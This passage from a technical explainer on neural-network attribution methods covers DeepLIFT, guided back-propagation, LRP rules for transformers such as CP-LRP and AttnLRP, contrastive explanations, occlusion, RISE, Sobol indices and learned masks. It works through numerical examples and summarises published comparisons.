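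In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. In the running example, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 at the reference (0, 0) to −1 at the input (1, 1), and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5, although the slope at the input is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each feature to the score is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

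The Rescale rule also removes the jump that gradient times input makes at a threshold. For the unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, with a reference of 0, the rule attributes 0.01 to x, while gradient times input attributes 10.01. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Integrated Gradients that uses an average slope at each activation function instead of averaging the whole network's gradient along a path. They found that the approximation is often good, although average slopes do not generally obey the chain rule.

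### When contributions cancel: the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). With the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU receives −2 at the input and 0 at the reference. It returns 0 both times, so its multiplier is 0 and all the credit goes to x1, as it does with Integrated Gradients.

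The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative contributions to a ReLU and averages each one's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. Here the contributions are +1 from x1 and −3 from x2. The +1 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1 if added first and has no effect if added second, so its average effect is 0.5. The −3 has no effect if added first and lowers the output from 1 to 0 if added second, so its average effect is −0.5. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output, x1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 gets 0.5.

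Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. They inserted motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind, and trained a network to detect GATA1 motifs, TAL1 motifs and the presence of both. Because they had inserted the motifs, they knew what the explanations should highlight. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed the TAL1 motif when explaining the output that required both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

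Using RevealCancel in the convolutional layers as well made the attributions noisier. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that when a motif detector stays inactive, its positive and negative inputs may be noise. Rescale assigns these inputs no importance, but RevealCancel treats the positive and negative ones separately and can assign importance to both. DeepLIFT, too, may therefore need different rules at different depths.

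They also erased up to 20% of the pixels of handwritten digits to turn one digit into another. Erasing pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the network's output more than erasing those chosen with the other backward methods tested, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was not common in this network.

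### DeepSHAP

RevealCancel uses its two orders to perform a Shapley calculation with two players, the positive part and the negative part. *ISeeU* (2019), a study of a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, describes how the chain rule then carries approximate Shapley values back to the inputs. DeepSHAP builds on this connection between DeepLIFT and Shapley values, and averages the attributions over many references.

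As with Expected Gradients, the averaged attributions add up to the score minus the references' mean score. In the running example, the reference (0, 0) gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). The reference (1, 0) has a score of 1 and gives attributions of (0, 0). Averaging the two sets gives (0.25, 0.25), which adds up to 0.5, the input's score of 1 minus the references' mean score of 0.5.

Like GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP does not in general give Shapley values. At the input (3, 1) with the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives 0.75 and 0.25, as Integrated Gradients does, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. RevealCancel does not fix this, because both contributions to the ReLU are negative. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), RevealCancel follows Rescale when dividing credit among contributions of the same sign.

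### Deconvolution and guided back-propagation

Two older methods change the backward pass without dividing up a score. Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to visualise what their network's neurons respond to, and in 2014 Springenberg and colleagues combined deconvolution with the gradient to make guided back-propagation. Both methods differ from an ordinary gradient only at the ReLUs. The table shows what a ReLU passes down when it receives a signal of 2 or −2 from above.

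| ReLU's input in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided back-propagation produces crisp pictures in which people easily recognise the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that this sharpness can be unrelated to the prediction. In a network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, both with random weights, guided back-propagation approximately reproduces the input image if there are enough filters, whichever class is being explained.

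The proof proceeds one small image patch at a time. The visualisation of a patch is a sum of the filters that are active there, each multiplied by the signal passed back from the layer above. A filter is active only if it matches the patch to some degree, so the average of many active random filters resembles the patch. In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative signals are equally common, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. Guided back-propagation discards the negative signals, so the filters add up to an approximation of the patch. Filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours are so small that about a thousand are enough for a close match.

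In this simple network, deconvolution produces noise because it includes inactive filters as well as active ones. Many networks add max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. With max-pooling, the backward signal reaches mostly active filters, so deconvolution also partly recovers the image.

The proof for random weights does not directly apply to trained networks. But when Nie and colleagues switched to another class's logit on a trained VGG-16, both methods' pictures of a tabby cat hardly changed, while the gradient map changed greatly. The DNA experiment gives similar evidence, since guided back-propagation times input credited TAL1 motifs for the output that detects only GATA1.

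### Why some LRP rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a similar failure in LRP's z⁺ rule, with a different cause. The rule never produces negative shares, so at each layer it multiplies the relevances by a non-negative matrix. The product of many such matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

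An example with two neurons per layer shows this. Suppose that at every layer the rule sends 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and sends 40% of the second neuron's relevance to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split after one layer is 0.70 to 0.30, and if it starts at the second, 0.40 to 0.60. After five layers, the splits are 0.572 to 0.428 and 0.570 to 0.430, so the starting point, which represents the class, has almost no influence on the split. Only the overall size of the relevance can still differ between classes, and scaling the heatmap removes that difference.

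Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. With the z⁺ rule, the maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical, and they stayed nearly the same when random numbers replaced the weights of the later layers. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. Much larger values of α and β can prevent convergence, but they make the maps noisy.

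The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. In DeepLIFT, a negative weight can turn positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation of the failure.

Defenders of LRP point out that the maps do change with the class when rules are mixed, with the basic rule used in the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues reply that in VGG-16 this only brightens or darkens regions of the heatmap on a coarse grid, while the detail within each region stays the same. Mixing rules did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer after average pooling.

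Contrastive LRP (Gu and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the relevance map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more sensitive to the class, but both maps still come from the same converging calculation.

Arras and colleagues argued in 2022 that these explanations do not have this problem. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the test on that study's images, which contain several objects, and found that the z⁺ maps for a correct and an incorrect class looked the same. The problem is easy to overlook on ImageNet because its photographs mostly show one kind of object. It may also do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local details predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. Users can check for it by comparing the explanations for two classes on the same image.

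### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both gradients and LRP rules from games in which two players move through the network from output to input. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and the game stops at an inactive ReLU. A feature's attribution is the weighted number of visits to it on one player's turns minus the weighted number on the other's.

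Each step of the Stopping Game moves to a random neuron, with probability proportional to the size of its weight, and multiplies the route's value by the sum of the sizes. For the network 3 × ReLU(2a − b) at a = 1, b = 1, the value is 3 after the first step and 3 · (2 + 1) = 9 after the second. The route ends at a with probability 2/3 and at b with probability 1/3. At b it is the opponent's turn, which makes the value negative. The expected contributions are therefore 6 for a and −3 for b, which are the network's slopes with respect to those inputs. The paper proves that the game gives the gradient for any ReLU network.

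In the Routing Game, players choose their own route and are rewarded for keeping their choices random. When the strength of this reward, called the temperature, has its standard value of 1, they choose each neuron with probability proportional to its contribution, which gives the alpha-beta rule. α and β set the weights of the positive and negative routes, and ε becomes an option to leave the game, which is attractive where contributions are small. Montavon and colleagues had derived the rule only for the case without negative relevance.

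The framework also suggests new rules. A lower temperature concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, and a higher one spreads it more widely. The exact results cover ReLU networks, and extend to attention layers only with the attention pattern held fixed. The paper warns that the same network can be described by different games, which may give other insights, so the derivation does not prove that the alpha-beta rule is the correct one.

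It does offer a new way to look at the loss of class information. When the trained weights were replaced with random ones, starting at the output, the distribution of routes changed almost as much as it does between two random networks, yet some heatmaps kept much of their structure. The routes therefore depend on the later layers, but adding them up into one number per pixel removes much of that information. Anyone who looks only at the heatmap still faces the problem that Sixt and colleagues found.

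## Back-propagation rules for transformers

LRP's basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, which the neuron sums using fixed weights. A transformer, the type of network behind language models and many recent image classifiers, also computes some of its weights from the input. Researchers have proposed several rules for this step, which differ in how much relevance they assign to the computed weights.

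### What attention computes

A transformer represents each token, such as a word or an image patch, by a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. An attention layer derives three further vectors from each one: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and a softmax turns the resulting match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of the values, weighted in this way. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

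Z = QKᵀ / √dk, A = softmax(Z), O = AV,

where dk is the length of a key. Each layer runs several such calculations, called heads, side by side. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Residual connections add the input of each step to its output, and layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale.

Suppose a token's match scores with two tokens are 1.10 and 0, so the softmax gives them attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the two tokens' values are 4 and −4, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

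### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention weights are an incomplete attribution because they leave out the values. In the example, the second token has a weight of 0.25 although it lowered the output. If the values were 0 and 8 with the same weights, the output would still be 2, but all of it would come from the second token.

The weights also describe only one layer. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to combine the layers. A common version, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, averages the attention weights over the heads, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across all L layers:

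Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I, rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(1).

Suppose that in each of two layers, token 1 has attention weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on token 2, while token 2 attends only to itself. Token 1's row of Â is then (0.6, 0.4). After two layers, rollout assigns 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36 of token 1's final vector to token 1 and 0.64 to token 2. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between two tokens. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

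Rollout still ignores the values and the feed-forward networks. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cite evidence that language models store factual knowledge in the feed-forward networks. Rollout also gives the same map for every class and cannot show evidence against a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* accepts this lack of class information because rollout reflects the network's routing more directly than a gradient does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to summarize how tokens exchange information through attention, which may not match how the token vectors change.

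### Why gradient times input loses the total

LRP's basic rule and gradient times input agree in a ReLU network, so *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient times input to identify two places where a transformer breaks conservation.

The attention head is one place where gradient times input can produce contributions that don't add up to the output, because the head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, the slopes are 3 and 2, so each factor receives a contribution of 6 and the total is twice the output. In an attention head, if the match scores and token vectors average to zero under the attention weights, the excess is twice their covariance multiplied by the slope of the network's score. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the match scores are computed from the same vectors.

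Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It replaces each number xi in a vector with

yi = (xi − mean) / √(ε + variance),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling all the inputs hardly changes the outputs, so the slopes multiplied by the inputs add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of the relevance that survives is 1 − variance / (ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about 0.001%.

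The softmax causes a further difficulty. When all N match scores are zero, it still returns weights of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. If a rule must divide all the relevance among the match scores, there is no sensible way to assign this part. Achtibat and colleagues report that most earlier attempts to assign it can become numerically unstable.

### CP-LRP: treating attention weights as constants

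Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the troublesome quantities as constants during the backward pass. Their method is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. With the attention weights fixed, an attention head is an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

R(Vi) = Σj [ Aji · Vi / Oj ] · R(Oj).

Here i is the token that supplies the value and j is the token that receives it. The rule applies to each component of the vectors separately. In the example with an output of 2, the values 4 and −4 receive relevances of 3 and −1. In layer normalisation, CP-LRP treats the factor 1/√(ε + variance) as a constant, so only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is also linear. A programmer only has to mark these quantities as constants and run gradient times input.

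To test the rankings, Ali and colleagues started with an empty input and added features in order of relevance while tracking the probability of the correct class. The table shows the average probability for two sets of film reviews, a set of molecules and a set of handwritten digits divided into superpixels.

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
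| Attention in the last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.862 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone did not change the result on the digits and slightly worsened it on IMDB. Gradient times input ranked the digits' superpixels almost as well as CP-LRP, even though its totals were nearly anticorrelated with the network's scores. A method can therefore violate conservation and still rank features well. On the digits, rollout was little better than a random order, but the last layer's weights alone were much better.

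"CP-LRP" does not always refer to the same calculation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early code, including that of Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the activation functions of the feed-forward networks.

### AttnLRP: giving the attention weights a share

If the attention weights are constants, the queries and keys get no relevance. Consider a model that answers a question about a passage. The question's words may determine which word of the passage the model attends to, but at that step CP-LRP credits only the values from the passage. Achtibat and colleagues object to this omission, and their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values:

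R(Aji) = Σp [ Aji · Vip / (2 · Ojp) ] · R(Ojp),

R(Vip) = Σj [ Aji · Vip / (2 · Ojp) ] · R(Ojp).

The index p runs over the components of the value vectors, and in practice a small ε keeps the denominators away from zero. For a product of two numbers, this equal split matches the Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the match scores:

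R(Zji) = Zji · [ R(Aji) − Aji · Σk R(Ajk) ].

This rule comes from the slopes of the softmax at the actual input. It lets a bias term absorb part of the relevance, so AttnLRP gives up exact conservation for stability. Finally, AttnLRP splits each match score's relevance equally between the query and the key. The table shows both methods applied to the example with an output of 2.

| Part of the calculation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
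|---|---|---|
| Value 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value −4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Query behind the match score 1.10 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Key behind the match score 1.10 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Query and key behind the match score 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1.82 |

The remaining 0.18 goes to the softmax's bias term. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through activation functions with one input and one output. For linear layers it uses the epsilon rule, or the gamma rule in vision transformers, whose maps are noisier. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful attributions than existing methods on vision transformers and on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5.

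### The same product, bracketed differently

Dividing relevance equally at every multiplication makes the result depend on the order in which a network multiplies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the function x1 · x2 · x3 at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

One network computes (x1 × x2) × x3 and another computes x1 × (x2 × x3), both with inputs 2, 3 and 4. In the first network, AttnLRP splits the output of 24 equally between the bracket and x3, then splits the bracket's 12 equally between x1 and x2, so the relevances are (6, 6, 12). In the second, x1 gets 12 and x2 and x3 get 6 each, which gives (12, 6, 6). The two networks have the same output and gradient for every input, but AttnLRP assigns them different relevances, so it violates implementation invariance.

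Single-feature occlusion, which hides one input at a time, assigns 24 to each input in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. These attributions sum to 72, so they are not complete. The Shapley values with a zero baseline are 8 each.

To test this in a trained network, You et al. used attention without a softmax, where (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. They built two networks that shared weights, classified small images of digits with 85% accuracy, and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients were identical. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. You et al. suspect that other rearrangements cause the same problem there, but they have not shown it.

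### Agreement with occlusion

You et al. also compared the methods on BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They hid one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and measured how strongly each method's attributions correlated with these changes. In a second test, they removed tokens cumulatively, starting once with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The larger the gap between the two results, the better the method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

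| Method | SST: correlation with occlusion | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with occlusion | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with occlusion than AttnLRP did. You et al. describe AttnLRP as the better method in deletion and insertion tests, but in their results it was better only on SST, and only narrowly. There, AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose removal destroys the prediction but worse at finding those the model doesn't need. On IMDB, CP-LRP was slightly better at both.

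Occlusion itself did worse than both LRP methods in the removal test on IMDB. A long review often contains several phrases that are each enough to determine the predicted class, like the two features in the running example. A low correlation with occlusion therefore doesn't always mean that an attribution method is faulty.

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement to its softmax rule, which relies on slopes at the actual input and so can suffer from saturation. Treating the attention weights as constants in a single layer helped most when that layer was in the middle or late part of the network, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on SST. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rule could be better. As with older forms of LRP, the best rule may depend on depth.

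### Relevance for positions

Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that LRP should also assign relevance to this information. Their method, positional-aware LRP, treats each input as a pair of a token and its position.

Some transformers add a learned position vector Pi to the token's own vector Ei. The method then divides the relevance of the sum in proportion to the two parts:

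R(Pi) = [ Pi / (Pi + Ei + ε) ] · R(Pi + Ei).

If one component has Ei = 3, Pi = 1 and a relevance of 8, the token receives 6 and the position 2. Leaving out the position's share would break conservation. Ali and colleagues avoided this by attributing the score to the sum of the two vectors, but their relevance values mix a word's meaning with its place in the sentence.

Many current language models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. For these models, the method computes the relevance of the rotations in each layer from the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the queries and keys. A token's final attribution is the positive relevance of its vector plus the positive relevance of its position in every layer. Because this sum leaves out negative relevance, the attributions no longer add up to the score, even though the propagation rules conserve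 relevance.

Bakish and colleagues report significantly better results than AttnLRP on text and images, including with the language model LLaMA 3. The relevance of the positions alone sometimes outperformed standard methods. Their image maps also cover more of the object, which may or may not reflect what the network used.

### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

Each new type of layer has so far needed its own LRP rule, and AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of every supported model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up all these layers. The paper's method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that a deep-learning framework keeps for computing gradients.

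That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. The slope of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the framework does not store a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues through the record until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct a and b. It then completes the division.

DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including Whisper, a speech model, and Mamba, a language model without attention. In a faithfulness test on the image network VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a specialised LRP implementation scored 1.69. The two scored equally on a vision transformer. Lee and Millan Arias call the method model-agnostic because it works on any architecture, but it needs white-box access.

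Having a rule for an operation does not guarantee that the rule divides relevance sensibly. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to each term's absolute size, a division that Bach and colleagues used as an example of a bad attribution. The method's rules also follow the order of operations, so the bracketing problem remains.

### Explaining one token instead of another

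A language model predicts its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and much of the input raises the logits of many tokens at once. Yin and Neubig (*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, 2022) therefore explain why a model predicted one token instead of another. For the text "Can you stop the dog from", they ask why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "crying". Without this contrast, gradient times input usually gives the highest attribution to the token just before the prediction.

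The score to explain is the difference between two logits. If h is the model's final vector and wt is the learned vector for token t (its unembedding vector), the logit of t is their product h · wt. For the predicted token t and the alternative c, the difference is

Δ = h · (wt − wc).

A word that raises both logits by 2 contributes nothing to Δ, while one that raises the first by 2 and the second by 0.5 contributes 1.5.

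In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this score with AttnLRP to study the mistakes of small Qwen3 language models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model continue correctly. One model, asked to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The gradient gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

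In a test on 60 failures, the highest-ranked input tokens were hidden until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This required hiding an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case, and the gradient in 96.7%. The test does not require the new output to be correct, and it includes no random ranking for comparison. The results support LRP over the gradient but show little difference between the two LRP methods.

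The approach applies only to the 17% to 41% of the original failures, depending on the benchmark, that had a suitable pair of tokens. The input attributions explained most of these failures in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent, but left many in mathematics unexplained. One model continued 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 with a 0 instead of a 1, which has more to do with its internal arithmetic than with any word in the question. Deciding whether a heatmap explains a failure also takes judgement. Two annotators initially agreed in 47% to 71% of cases, and in 88% after they discussed their criteria.

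Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to reduce hallucinations as well as diagnose them. They found that models that answer questions about images or sound often hallucinate when AttnLRP assigns little relevance to the image or sound tokens. Adjusting the keys and values to raise that relevance increased the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.5, from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about which objects a photograph contains. In captions, the model invented fewer objects but also mentioned slightly fewer of those present. They call their method LIME, but it is unrelated to the surrogate method of Ribeiro and colleagues.

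### Sending the target backward

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the unembedding vector itself. One could measure an input token's contribution by sending its vector forward through the network, with everything else frozen, and multiplying the result by wt. This takes a separate forward pass for each token. Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) instead sends wt backward once and computes, for each position in each layer, the direction that would raise the logit. With t(l) for this direction at layer l, the steps are

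t_mid = t(l+1) + g_ff(t(l+1)), t(l) = t_mid + g_att(t_mid),

where g_ff and g_att are linear approximations of the feed-forward network and the attention layer, run in reverse. The first term in each sum is the residual connection. A token's attribution is its input vector multiplied by t(0) at its position. LTP thus passes back a kind of multiplier, as DeepLIFT does, and brings in the input only at the end.

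Within attention, LTP gives adjustable weights to the routes through the values, queries and keys. The defaults are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, as in AttnLRP, and LTP also takes its treatment of the softmax from Achtibat and colleagues. Setting the value weight to 1 would amount to treating the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Jantsch and colleagues varied this balance, and a similar one in the feed-forward networks, on a set of factual sentences. Attributions to input tokens were most faithful when 50% to 70% of the weight went to the content routes, which include the values. The best setting for this task was closer to AttnLRP's equal split than to CP-LRP's weight of 1.

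Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B by erasing either the highest-ranked tokens or all the others, and combined the results into one score. LTP scored 28.1 on the factual sentences, 74.8 on questions about a passage and 30.2 on film reviews. The best competing methods all used raw attention weights and scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. Attention weights came close when the answer lay in one part of the text, but did poorly when the evidence was spread over a whole review. On the passages, LTP was more than 40 times faster than activation patching, which alters one component at a time and reruns the model.

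The comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the methods LTP most resembles, so it does not show whether LTP improves on them. Methods of this kind can also rank a network's internal components, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) got better results than AttnLRP on that task by learning which components to mask.

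## Hiding parts of the input: occlusion, random masks and learned masks

Back-propagation rules depend on the types of layer in a network, but hiding part of an input and rerunning the model works with any layers. Occlusion hides parts in a fixed pattern, RISE hides them at random, and learned-mask methods search for the region that matters most to the output. The attributions depend on which parts a method hides together and what it replaces them with.

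### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The car example shows that a strong activation inside the network does not reveal what the prediction depends on.

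Successive positions of the square usually overlap, so a program has to combine their results. Write x(t) for the input with window t covered. The drop in score for that window is

Rt = f(x) − f(x(t)),

and the attribution of a feature is the average of Rt over all windows that contain it. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, use this version on voltage recordings from power grids. Their window covers 64 samples, one full cycle of the voltage, and moves 8 samples at a time. For photographs, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a window of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this window has 21 positions in each direction, so one explanation takes 441 runs of the model, plus one for the intact image.

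The window size is a matter of judgement. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The size also determines which features the window hides together. In the running example, where either feature alone is enough for the full score of 1, occluding one feature at a time gives attributions of (0, 0). A window that covers both features lowers the score from 1 to 0, so both get an attribution of 1.

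The same thing can happen in a photograph of a face, where covering one eye may hardly change the prediction but covering both changes it a lot (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*). Trying every combination of regions would reveal all such cases, but even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion combinations. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, call this explosion in the number of combinations the main challenge for attribution methods.

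### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) tries a random selection of these combinations:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 (keep) with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which gives the mask soft edges, and cut out 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden pixels towards zero, and record the probability of the class.
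4. Repeat this N times and average the masks, weighting each by its recorded probability.

Write Mk(i) for the value of mask k at pixel i, and E[M(i)] for its expected value, which is 1/2 here. The attribution is

ai = (1 / (N · E[M(i)])) · Σk f(x ⊙ Mk) · Mk(i),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They avoid hiding pixels independently because scattered small changes can affect a network's output erratically, and because the number of possible masks would be far larger.

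*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, RISE's attribution for a pixel is the average prediction over the masks that keep it. In the running example, the score is 1 whenever x1 or x2 is kept, so RISE gives each an attribution of 1. These attributions add up to 2 although the score is 1, so they are not shares of the score.

A third feature that the network ignored would get 0.75, the average score over all masks. Only the differences within a RISE map are therefore informative, because a feature can have a high value without contributing anything. Sampling also causes noise. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, not the actual number, so a pixel that more masks keep by chance gets a higher value even if it has no effect. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some maps have noisy backgrounds, especially when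 the objects vary in size.

RISE can still help explain a classifier's mistakes. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of each word as the score.

### Sobol indices

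Fel and colleagues also hide random combinations of regions, but they measure how much of the variation in the score each region explains. Write F for the score of a masked input, Mi for the mask value of region i and M∼i for the mask values of all the other regions. The first-order and total Sobol indices are

Si = Var(E[F | Mi]) / Var(F) and Ti = E[Var(F | M∼i)] / Var(F).

Si is the share of the score's variance that region i explains alone, and Ti also includes what it explains jointly with other regions. In the running example, the four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so their variance is 3/16 if each feature is kept with probability 1/2. The average score is 1 when x1 is kept and 1/2 when x1 is hidden. These two averages have a variance of 1/16, so S1 is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. T1 uses the variance that remains when x2 is fixed. This variance is 0 when x2 is kept, because x1 then has no effect,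 and 1/4 when x2 is hidden, because x1 then moves the score between 0 and 1. The average is 1/8, so T1 is (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3.

For the function (x1 + x2)/2, Si and Ti are both 1/2. In the running example they differ, which shows that the features interact. This interaction cannot be seen from the Shapley values, which are 0.5 for each feature. However, the indices measure variance, which has no sign, so a region that lowers the score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount.

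Fel and colleagues use masks that can fade regions partially or hide them completely. They choose the masks with quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which cover the possible combinations more evenly than random draws, so the method needs fewer runs of the classifier.

### Learned masks

RISE and Sobol attribution combine the results of thousands of masks, none of which is an explanation by itself. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one mask that is. Each pixel has a mask value mi between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for example with a blurred version. Write Φ(x; m) for the altered image. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to minimise

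λ · Σ (1 − mi) + f(Φ(x; m)).

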